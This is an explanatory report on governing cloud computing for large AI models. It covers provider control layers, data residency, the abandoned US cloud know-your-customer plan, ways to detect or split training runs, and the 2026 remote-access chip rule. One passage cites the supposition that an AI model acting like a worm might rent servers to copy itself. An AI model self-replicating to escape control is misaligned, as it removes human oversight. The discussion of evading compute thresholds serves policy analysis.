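# Cloud computing governance for large-scale AI: control of compute, data location and responsibility for processing

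## How AI computing is rented and who controls each layer

Cloud computing is the renting of computers over a network. A provider builds and equips a data centre, and customers pay to run their software on its machines. Training a large AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together, often for months, and answering users' requests takes more chips for as long as the model is on sale. Most leading developers do not own that much hardware, so they rent it, sometimes from a company that sells a competing model.

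Three questions show how the parties divide power over a rented machine: who may use the computing, where the parties hold and process the data and models, and who is responsible for the processing. These questions matter for the safety of trained models because a model physically consists of a file of numbers (its weights) and the machines that run it. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the model, and whoever controls the machines can switch that copy off.

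### Ways of getting computing

A developer with enough capital can use its own data centres. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory mostly work this way, on hardware that belongs to the parent company. A developer can also lease a site that someone else builds and runs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began signing such leases around the end of September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports from the company's share prospectus that partners find the land and power and manage the buildings, while Anthropic pays $125.2 billion in rent over five years. The headline calls these Anthropic's "own data centers", but other companies will control physical access to them.

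Many developers rent the chips themselves. The trade calls this infrastructure as a service (IaaS): the provider supplies raw computing, storage and networking, and the customer installs its own software on top. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the three largest clouds. Specialist GPU clouds such as CoreWeave, also called neoclouds, concentrate on AI chips. The two kinds of seller overlap, because Microsoft takes some capacity from neoclouds and rents it on, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes. A customer's landlord may therefore be somebody else's tenant. (A tenant, in cloud computing, is a customer whose work runs on a provider's machines behind a partition that keeps other customers out.)

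In a managed model service, the customer sends requests to a model that the cloud provider or the model's developer runs, and gets back answers without renting any machines. Amazon Bedrock, sold by Amazon's cloud division AWS, is one such service.

Anthropic uses nearly every route at once. It buys from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, has agreed to take up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029, and has written software that shifts work between different makers' chips. In its prospectus, as Forlini reports it, Anthropic warns investors that its three big suppliers are also competitors, which could put their own needs first and could "gain insight" into how its business runs. Contract terms can also decide who may use the chips before any regulator gets involved. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an advisory newsletter's reading of the revised filing,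 either side can end the SpaceX supply on 90 days' notice, and notice on the first of two agreements is possible from January 2027.

### Who owns the chips

The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies hold just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or the capacity they rent abroad.

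Epoch calculates "H100-equivalents" by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's rate and multiplying by the number of chips, so the unit does not account for differences in how well chips perform on real work. Epoch also treats ownership loosely, counting some data centres as a technology company's even where outside investors own part of them.

OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), but both owned very little of that capacity. Together with Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and SpaceX's AI division, they used roughly 6 million. Google's quarter share implies a world total near 20 million, so most of the world's AI chips were apparently not serving these five best-known developers but were used for other work, such as choosing advertisements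 or serving other cloud customers. These totals are already low because capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, as Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, though the shares have changed more slowly.

Because of this concentration, a government could reach most of the hardware with a rule that binds five companies. Such a rule would still miss CoreWeave and SpaceX, which both supply leading developers.

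### From the building to the data

The table shows how two jobs pass through the layers. One is a training run on rented chips, and the other is a user's request to a recent Claude model through Amazon Bedrock, where AWS runs the model. A "region" is a named group of data centres in one part of the world, and customers generally choose one when they set up a service.

| Layer | Training run on rented chips | Request through Amazon Bedrock |
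|---|---|---|
| Building and power | The provider (or its landlord) sees the power draw and can cut the supply | AWS has the same powers |
| Chips | The provider knows their type, number and hours of use, and can withdraw them | AWS decides which chips do the work |
| Network | The provider sees the volume and timing of traffic and can block it | AWS carries the request, to another region if the customer has allowed that |
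| Provider's management software | The provider sees account and payment details and can suspend the account | AWS checks the customer's permissions and can refuse the request |
| Customer's software | The developer writes and changes it; the provider can only stop the machine under it | The customer controls its own application; AWS sees what the application sends |
| Weights | The developer controls them, though they sit on the provider's equipment | AWS holds a copy in an account closed to Anthropic |
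| Data | The provider does not normally read the training data | AWS may keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days; Anthropic does not receive them |

The left-hand column rests largely on *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which draws on the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviews with six of them. Its main finding is that providers learn a great deal about customers just from billing them and keeping machines healthy. Customers give names, addresses and card details when they open an account, though a determined customer can fake many of these. The hardware a customer requests and the hours it runs are very hard or impossible to disguise. Many providers also record power consumption, traffic between machines and how busy each chip is. Providers design their systems not to inspect code, training data or settings, and their terms allow access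 to these only with permission, for maintenance, or under legal compulsion. External measurements are often enough to guess what kind of work a machine is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) told training from other work with 97% accuracy by measuring the power draw of a single chip.

A cloud provider can immediately stop everything a customer is running by closing the account. But Heim and colleagues point out that the provider cannot identify one dangerous model among several run by the same customer without looking at the customer's code or data.

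The other concern at this level is theft of the model weights, which the provider and developer share the work of preventing. The provider protects the premises, firmware and network, while the developer controls its staff's access and protects the software it installs. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that good practice on both sides would stop most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly fail against a state-backed group.

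### How large is a training run?

A training run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. One operation on decimal numbers is a FLOP, and the total follows from four quantities:

**training FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds**

The third quantity is there because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Take the H100, with a peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, the figure in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Ninety days are 7.776 million seconds. At 34% of peak, one chip gets through about 5.2 × 10²¹ operations in that time. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which a US executive order of 2023 required a report, then needs about 19,000 chips, or about 38,000 if the developer trains in 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at half the speed. (Heim and colleagues give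 around 60,000 for the same period and the same 34%. The formula does not bear that out.)

Current models are well past that mark. The highest estimate in the figures Our World in Data published in December 2026 is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the 8-bit assumptions above, training it would take about 180,000 H100s running for 90 days, or about a tenth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real precision or utilisation, so this gives only a rough sense of scale.

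The formula is useful for oversight because a provider already knows most of the inputs. Chip type, chip count and hours are on the bill. The provider may not know utilisation, but it cannot exceed 100%, so the provider can always calculate a maximum. A customer with 10,000 H100s for 30 days cannot perform more than about 5.1 × 10²⁵ 8-bit operations on them, so the provider can rule out a 10²⁶ run without inspecting the customer's code. This maximum covers only one provider's machines, though, and a developer could train a model partly in one cloud and then continue in another. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total, since a very high rate is suspicious even when the total stays under the limit.

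### One request, two routes

AWS customers can reach Claude in two easily confused ways. One is Bedrock, which AWS runs entirely. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS keeps a separate account for each model developer in each region, copies the developer's software into it, and gives the developer no access to the account. Anthropic therefore cannot see the logs, prompts or answers.

The second route, Claude Platform on AWS, opened to all customers in May 2026. The customer signs in and pays through AWS, but Anthropic operates the service, and AWS (2026) stated at the launch that the data goes outside the AWS security boundary. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* names Anthropic as the "data processor" for prompts and answers, a term from data protection law for a party that handles data on someone else's instructions. AWS handles only the billing and identity records. Anthropic also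 warns that the data may not reside in AWS at all, and advises organisations that need AWS to be the only processor to use Bedrock.

Who monitors for misuse also depends on the route a customer chooses. Under the terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic on Bedrock for up to 30 days and runs automated checks on it, and AWS staff may read what the checks flag. AWS may suspend a customer's access if the customer does not answer questions about suspected abuse. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Anthropic requires human review as a condition of offering these models, and customers whose settings forbid it get an error message instead of an answer. Anthropic also decides which customers are eligible for an exemption. AWS does not keep any traffic for the older Claude Opus 4.8.

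AWS staff may read a suspicious prompt, but the model's developer, who knows the model best, sets the conditions and never sees the prompt. This arrangement is recent. In June 2026 AWS's *Data retention* still described a setting that let AWS share customers' data with the developer, and some models required it. By October AWS had replaced that with review by its own staff. A provider's account of who can see customers' data may therefore be out of date.

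### Permissions, logs and encryption

Customers also have their own controls. Access permissions determine what each employee or program may do, and they can enforce a policy across a whole company. For example, an AWS customer can write a rule that stops all its accounts from choosing any retention setting except "none". The retention setting applies region by region, so if a company forbids retention in one region but overlooks another, each model's default applies in the overlooked region. Logs record who did what and when, and they are often the only evidence after an incident. They can also leak confidential information, so AWS tells customers to keep it out of labels and name fields, where the text may end up in billing or diagnostic logs.

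Encryption scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it. Encryption in storage protects data from someone who takes the disk, but it matters who holds the key. Encryption in transit protects data moving across a network, and AWS refuses connections below a set standard. Neither helps during computation, because an ordinary chip has to work on unscrambled data. Encryption in use, which hides data even from the machine's operator, needs special hardware.

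### Residency, localisation and sovereignty

Data residency, data localisation and data sovereignty are different things, though the terms are often used interchangeably. Data residency is a commitment to keep data in a named place, usually made in a contract or through a service setting. A data localisation law requires certain data, such as health records, to stay on a state's territory. Data sovereignty is broader and means freedom from legal or practical control by a foreign state or company. For example, a French hospital that keeps its records in an American provider's Paris data centre has residency, and would comply with a law requiring the records to stay in France. But it lacks sovereignty if an American court can order the provider to hand over the records, or if the provider can turn off the service.

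A customer's choice of region may not determine where data is processed or stored. On Claude Platform on AWS, the region determines which gateway receives the request and where AWS keeps its own records, but not where the model runs. The customer sets that separately to either "US", at a 10% higher price, or "Global", meaning any data centre that Anthropic operates. A customer in Frankfurt can therefore choose a European region and still have no way to keep the processing in Europe. On Bedrock, if a customer lets AWS send requests to other regions when capacity is short, AWS stores any prompts it retains in the region that processed them.

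Model weights, like data, are stored in particular places, though residency promises seldom mention them. AWS keeps a deployment account for each model developer in every region where Bedrock operates, so copies of one model can be stored in many countries at once. A government that can send officers into a data center has some control over the copy stored there.

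## The US plan to identify cloud customers and report large training runs

Cloud providers already hold most of the information a government would need to detect a large training run. Between 2021 and 2024, US officials drew up a plan to require providers to check the identity of foreign customers and tell the government when such a customer trained a very large model. The plan never took effect, but similar identity checks have since been added to the export rules for AI chips.

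### From hackers to large models

The plan was originally meant to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers to attack American targets. A hacker can open an account under a false name, steal a company's data, and move to another provider's machines before investigators learn who rented the first ones. On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Such a requirement is usually called know-your-customer (KYC), a term from banking.

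Commerce had 180 days to propose the rules, according to a summary on the law site LexBlog. It took three years, and by then people who worried about AI had found another use for identifying cloud customers. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, started from a gap in export controls. Since October 2022 the US had restricted sales of the best AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet. A bill in Congress would have banned this. Egan and Heim thought a ban would lose American cloud providers business while China built up its own supply. They also pointed out that renting has an advantage over selling for the US government, because nobody can take back an exported chip or control what its owner does with it, while a cloud provider can switch off a rented chip and see how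 much each customer uses.

Egan and Heim wanted the government to allow the renting of computing power, monitor it, and cut off particular customers. Their scheme would apply only above a threshold of total arithmetic operations, set high enough that most customers would never come near it. Providers could apply the threshold using their billing records. Egan and Heim also mention in a footnote that an AI model behaving like a computer worm might try to rent servers to copy itself. That would be harder if providers required a real legal person behind every account.

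President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, brought AI into the cloud rules by directing the Commerce Department to make providers report any foreign customer training a large model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". The phrase is clumsy, probably because the order was extending a scheme against hackers. The order also extended the identity checks to foreign resellers, which rent American computing and rent it out to others.

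### What providers would have had to do

In January 2024, Commerce proposed rules for both orders together in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs Commerce's export controls. The proposal covered American companies, including resellers, that let customers run software of their own choosing on rented computing, even in free trials. A managed model service does not seem to fit that definition.

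Each provider would have had to collect every customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, payment details and internet addresses, and then verify the identity of foreign customers. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify any foreign individual who owned at least 25% of it or had substantial control over it. BIS left out national identity numbers because it considered them too burdensome. Providers could have chosen their own verification methods if these gave them a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. They would also have needed a written plan for failed checks, such as refusing the account or monitoring it closely while they tried again.

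The provider had to record what evidence the customer offered, how it checked that evidence, and how it settled any discrepancy. It had to keep the record for two years after the customer last used or closed the account. Once a year it had to certify to Commerce that its procedures were up to date and state how often it had failed to verify a customer. Foreign resellers needed the same procedures, and an American provider had 30 days to stop working with a reseller once it had evidence that the reseller was not following them.

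Providers had a separate duty to report training. A provider had to report any transaction that resulted, or could result, in a foreign person training a large model of the specified kind, within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. BIS defined knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the duty by ignoring its own billing records. In one of BIS's examples, an American company invests in a foreign AI developer and pays partly in cloud credits. The investor has to report if it has reason to believe the credits will be used for a large training run.

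The report would identify the customer and its ultimate owners and give the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and the model of chip. It would also describe how the customer protected its model weights, and list any thefts of weights or source code in the previous four years. A provider can work out the number of operations from its own records, but it would usually have had to rely on the customer to disclose thefts honestly.

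BIS planned to publish the technical conditions that define a reportable training run separately from the proposal and revise them as the technology changed. Until then, the threshold would have been 10²⁶ operations, the figure in Biden's order. Deliberate violations could bring fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

The scheme would have done little for AI safety beyond providing information. Officials would have learned that a training run existed, who was paying for it and roughly how large it was, but not what the model could do. Providers would not have had to wait for a response before letting the run go ahead. The cloud reports also did not cover American developers' runs, though Biden's order separately required the developers themselves to report.

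### Proposals for a larger role

Soon after the proposal appeared, Heim and colleagues argued that cloud providers could do considerably more than it required. Governments already have airlines check passengers' identities and deny boarding to some of them, and have banks keep records and block suspicious payments. The table compares the four jobs Heim and colleagues wanted providers to take on with the rules BIS had proposed.

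| Job | Examples from Heim and colleagues | BIS's proposal of January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect weights, training data and large deployed models from attack | Report how the customer protects its weights; no standard for protecting them |
| Record keeper | Keep figures on who uses how much computing | Keep identity records on foreign customers; report their large training runs |
| Verifier | Check identities, and check whether a run has crossed a legal threshold | Check identities of foreign customers only |
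| Enforcer | Refuse computing to unlicensed developers; disable a model that spreads like a worm | Refuse or restrict accounts for named foreign persons, or for customers in named countries, on grounds of hacking |

They also wanted to include American customers who use as much computing as the largest models require, since a dangerous model can come from an American company as easily as from a foreign one. But they accept that a provider cannot check what data a customer trained a model on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. A provider can readily tell that a model is large, but someone else has to judge whether it is dangerous.

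California's legislature came closer to creating this larger role in 2024, when it passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large models. Part of the bill applied to operators of computing clusters, defined as networked machines able to perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second. When a customer, American or foreign, rented enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity and payment details, ask about the business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

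The federal plan stalled a few months later. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order, which had required the training reports and the reseller checks. He kept his own 2021 order, so Commerce could still have finished the identity checks for direct customers, but it has not. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the proposal as not enacted, but relies on a copy from March 2025. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year names three main actions for BIS, on AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones, none of which concerns cloud customers. The statement covers only the most important rules, so Commerce may not have abandoned the idea. There is no sign of a final rule or a formal withdrawal.

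### Spotting a run from outside

Any reporting duty assumes that a provider can recognise a large training run. Take a run of 10²⁶ operations that lasts 100 days, on Nvidia H100 chips doing 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of their peak speed. An H100's 16-bit peak is about 990 trillion operations a second, and 100 days are 8.64 million seconds, so one chip performs

**990 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10²¹ operations**

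and the run needs about 29,000 chips. The customer's bill would show 70 million chip-hours, which at an assumed $2 an hour comes to $140 million. No provider could overlook such a customer.

The bill does not show what the chips were doing, and a company that answers millions of users' requests might rent as many as one training a large model. But the two kinds of work tend to look different from outside. In a conventional training run, thousands of chips work on one model and exchange results after every step, so traffic between the machines is heavy and follows a regular rhythm. Power use across the whole cluster rises and falls with the same rhythm for weeks. Chips that serve users work in small, largely independent groups, more of their traffic goes to the outside world, and their load usually follows the users' day and night.

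Some training no longer fits this description. In reinforcement learning, which takes up a growing share of developers' computing, the model produces large numbers of answers and then learns from the ones that score well. The chips spend much of that time doing the same work as chips that serve users. A customer could also disguise training by adding dummy work or varying the timing. Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that providers could probably develop ways to classify work from such signals, but they listed robustness against evasion as an unsolved problem.

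In a 2026 test, Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip's power draw to distinguish training from other work with 97% accuracy. Even a 3% error rate can make most flags false when few jobs are training runs. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are training runs, and the classifier is wrong 3% of the time in both directions. It will find nearly all of the 10 but also flag about 30 of the other 990, so about three in four flags will be false. It therefore makes sense to start with billing records. Very few customers rent enough chips to reach 10²⁶ operations, and a provider could examine those few by hand or ask them what they are doing.

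### Splitting a run across providers

The same developer could split its run equally across three clouds. Each provider would rent it fewer than 10,000 chips and record about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. If each applied a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to its own records, none would report the run.

Running all three parts at once is technically difficult because connections between distant data centres are much slower than those inside one. It would be easier to use the clouds in turn, training on 29,000 chips for about 33 days in one and then copying the partly trained model to the next. Each provider would again see only a third of the total computation, but it would see the full rate. A second threshold based on that rate, which Heim and colleagues favour, could therefore catch the run if it were set low enough. SB 1047's duties began at 10²⁰ operations a second. Since 29,000 H100s reach only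 about 6 × 10¹⁹ even in faster 8-bit arithmetic, the bill would not have covered a data centre with room for just this one run.

Providers could also count the operations a customer's chips could perform instead of estimating how many they did perform. A third of the chips, running at full speed in 8-bit arithmetic for 100 days, could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations. By this count, all three providers would have to report, and the developer would need at least six clouds to stay under the threshold. BIS's wording, which covered transactions that "could result" in a large model, could be read to allow this method. But the method overstates the size of the run fivefold. Any foreign customer with about 5,900 H100s for 100 days would reach the threshold, even if it trained nothing, so providers would again have to separate training from other work.

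A more reliable way to find a training run split across providers is to add up the computing power each one supplied. A government could do this if providers reported at a much lower threshold, or providers could compare records among themselves. Egan and Heim noted that competitors who share customer information might breach antitrust law, and asked the government for guidance on what it would allow. Either method gives the correct total only if the providers know that they have the same customer. A developer can set up a separate company for each cloud, so checking who owns a customer matters more for finding split runs than measuring chips or power.

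### The objections

Business groups mostly objected to the cost. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called KYC costly and "ineffective at reducing abuse of IaaS at scale", and wanted the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order. BIS had estimated the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, a range too wide to be very useful. The low figure assumes 25 affected companies and the high one 1,837, because BIS did not know how many resellers there were. Even the high figure assumes that each company checks only 1,000 new accounts a year, at 20 minutes each. The largest cloud providers almost certainly open far more foreign accounts than that.

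This is a serious objection to checking every foreign customer, the part of the plan aimed at hackers, but it has little force against a scheme like Egan and Heim's. A provider with a $140 million customer can afford to find out who it is, and its sales staff would probably want to know anyway. BIS heard as early as 2021 that skilled criminals will get round identity checks, and this complaint also applies more to hackers than to customers of that size. A hacker who needs one server for a week can use a stolen card, but someone who needs 29,000 chips for 100 days has to pass for a large, solvent company, which is possible with a front company but a good deal harder.

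On privacy, Heim and colleagues reply that providers already have most of the data and need not read customers' code. That is fair, but a customer who gives a provider payment details and IP addresses for billing has not agreed to have them passed to a foreign government. Several commenters on the 2021 order asked how the rules would fit with European data protection law. A high threshold also helps protect privacy, because it excludes ordinary customers, and the few it covers are mostly companies rather than private individuals.

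Some of the same commenters also warned that foreign companies would move to foreign clouds. Under BIS's proposal, they might have been able to simply switch to a foreign subsidiary of an American provider, because such a subsidiary did not count as an American provider. Customers training the largest models have few other places to go as long as five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, which gives the US some time. But Heim and colleagues expect such a scheme to work in the long run only if other countries adopt it.

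A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud provider to report its training runs. Google and Meta are in this position, and so is any foreign company that can buy enough chips. Both papers suggest extending the duties to computing that a company uses internally. This would close the gap in the rules, but these developers would be reporting on themselves. Reporting through cloud providers was attractive because a separate company, with its own records and legal liability, could contradict the developer.

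Finally, a fixed threshold becomes outdated. When Biden signed his order, 10²⁶ operations was more than any known training run had used, and the largest models are now far past it. The EU's AI Act sets its own threshold at 10²⁵, and California's later law SB 53 uses 10²⁶. As developers spend more, a fixed threshold catches more models, many of them unremarkable by then. As they learn to train more efficiently, a model with a given ability needs fewer operations and may fall below the threshold. Egan and Heim wanted regular reviews for this reason, and BIS planned to change its conditions by a simple notice. But the two trends call for opposite changes to the threshold. Raising it to keep the number of reports manageable also exempts more capable models, and nobody has found a measure that reflects a model's abilities better and is as easy to work out from a customer's bill.

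### Identity checks in the chip export rules

Know-your-customer (KYC) requirements did enter US rules in January 2026, through chip export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, and chips of similar or lower performance. Officials previously presumed they would refuse licences to export these chips to China. They now consider each application on its merits if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

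The rule applies to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, the same as the H100, so its TPP is about 15,800.

Several conditions protect American supply. For example, the total computing power of a chip model shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of what has been shipped to customers in the United States. Other conditions concern the chips' users, including remote users. The exporter must obtain a description of the buyer's KYC procedures and pass it to BIS. It must also list the intended remote users who are located in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or whose parent company is headquartered there, and confirm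 that no military user or company under US trade restrictions will get remote access.

If the buyer rents out the chips, the conditions also cover the models trained on them. The buyer may not transfer the weights to any user not disclosed in the application unless BIS agrees. The 2024 proposal would have required information on how a customer guarded its weights, but would not have restricted who could receive them. The 2026 rule, however, has no threshold for training runs and does not require a report when one begins.

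An exporter that meets every condition will have its application considered but may still be refused a licence. If it cannot provide the certifications, the earlier presumption of refusal applies. The checks therefore bind only companies willing to accept them to get these chips. For chips in data centres outside China, a separate rule of November 2026 requires a licence when the operator supplies significant computing to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

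The 2026 conditions also have the problem that Egan and Heim described in 2023. Under the abandoned plan, an American provider would have checked the customer and could have cut off its computing the same day. Under the export rule, the operator of a data centre in China does the checks, and the US government cannot switch off the chips. BIS intends to confirm the exporters' statements routinely, by "any methods it deems appropriate", but if it finds an undisclosed user, its main recourse is to refuse the next shipment.

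## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips

For years, Chinese companies that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could rent access to them in other countries. US export controls cover goods, software and technical knowledge that cross a border or pass to another person, and a customer who logs in to a remote machine receives none of these. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre in any country now needs a licence if the data centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or certain other states.

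### Why renting was legal

The gap dates from January 2009, when BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud fell outside the export rules. It repeated this conclusion in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Similarly, BIS did not count a foreign customer's use of a program on an American server as an export, as long as the customer could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

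The opinions mattered much more after October 2022, when the US began restricting sales of AI chips to China. BIS extended the restrictions to Chinese companies abroad in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From November 2023, an exporter needed a licence to send the chips to any company headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries (Country Group D:5 in the regulations) include China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. A Chinese developer's subsidiary in Singapore therefore could not buy the chips without a licence, but it could rent them from a Singaporean company.

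In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which moved the headquarters test into a new worldwide licensing system. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce that system, and some exporters later asked whether the headquarters test still restricted chip purchases. BIS answered a year later, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the test still applied. The same guidance let "bona fide" data centre operators keep using and servicing the chips they already had "until further notice".

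### Megaspeed and the evidence of renting

Much of the public evidence concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023 by the Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang. *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by Free Malaysia Today, reports that Nvidia approved the company within four days and that it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. The Associated Press reports in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) that Megaspeed supplies Chinese companies with computing from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region.

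Reuters reviewed Megaspeed's internal records and counted about $13.3 billion of deals in 2024 and 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The total includes deposits, loans and linked transactions, so it is a poor measure of how much computing anyone rented. Alibaba's Singapore unit appears often in the records, with billions in refundable deposits and agreements for computing capacity through 2028. Some agreements cover systems with Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H100 and H200. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips in the state of Johor for Alibaba.

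The 2009 opinion suggests that renting the chips to Alibaba was lawful if they stayed in Malaysia and belonged to Megaspeed. BIS makes several claims in the new rule about the legal status of earlier arrangements like this one, but Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable.

US officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting the chips themselves to China, which was clearly illegal. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) confirmed that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and that American agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company the same month. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. In the statement, the departments announced no charges against Megaspeed and referred only to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

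Singapore police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role, and they are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. The company says its business is lawful and that Huang left in August 2025. Bloomberg has since reported that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to her. If that report is correct, banned chips reached China, but Huang's link to the building does not prove that Megaspeed supplied them.

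The evidence about Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, is also mixed. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused it of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and of using GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Buying the servers without a licence would have broken the headquarters rule, but using someone else's remotely probably would not have. There is better evidence that Moonshot depends on some kind of foreign computing, because people familiar with the company have described what it would lose without it.

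### How the rule works

The new control, section 744.24 of the US export regulations, covers the movement of chips. BIS still does not treat logging in to a computer as an export, so the control narrows the 2009 and 2014 opinions without overturning them entirely, according to Wiley. A company needs a licence to export advanced chips, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a country if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to D:5 or Macau companies. The same applies to servers containing the chips and to related software and technology. The US asserts this authority even over deals between two foreign companies, and does not exempt foreign-made servers with only a small share of American parts.

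"Knowledge" is as broad here as in the 2024 proposal, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, requires exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers and on who directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. Data centres must therefore do some of the customer checks that the abandoned 2024 plan would have required.

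The headquarters test carries over from the 2023 rule. Suppose a developer in Beijing owns a company in Singapore, which owns one in Malaysia that rents chips in Johor. The Malaysian company is a Chinese customer under the rule because its ultimate parent is in Beijing. Renting through an independent reseller should not avoid the rule, since it also covers indirect access.

Computing becomes "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), added up over all the chips. The count covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It is less clear whether computing for different customers is added together. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers to computing for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refer to "companies". Under Morrison Foerster's wording, two unrelated Chinese customers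 with 400 H100s each would put a data centre over the limit. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider keeping computing for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

The rule also covers changes in how chips are used after export. If an operator in Jakarta imports chips to serve Indonesian banks and two years later wants to rent them to a Chinese developer, it needs a licence before it makes the change. This applies even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. Without this provision, an operator could avoid the licence requirement by waiting until the chips had arrived before taking on such customers.

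Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS considers applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban on renting to Chinese companies. The rule sets no safety conditions for the models that these companies train on the chips.

The exemption for "commercial recommender systems" will be hard to apply. BIS does not require a licence for these systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media, because it considers them less of a threat to national security. An operator can otherwise apply the threshold just by counting chips, but for this exemption it also has to know what the chips are doing. Alibaba, for instance, runs online shops and develops the Qwen language models, and both kinds of work can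 run on the same hardware. The operator would have to rely on what the customer says or use outside measurements that are still easy to fool.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with an American ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement if the supplier files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The exemption lets an American cloud company expand in Johor more easily than a Malaysian one, which favours the companies that already own most of the world's AI computing. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

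### The end of the control on model weights

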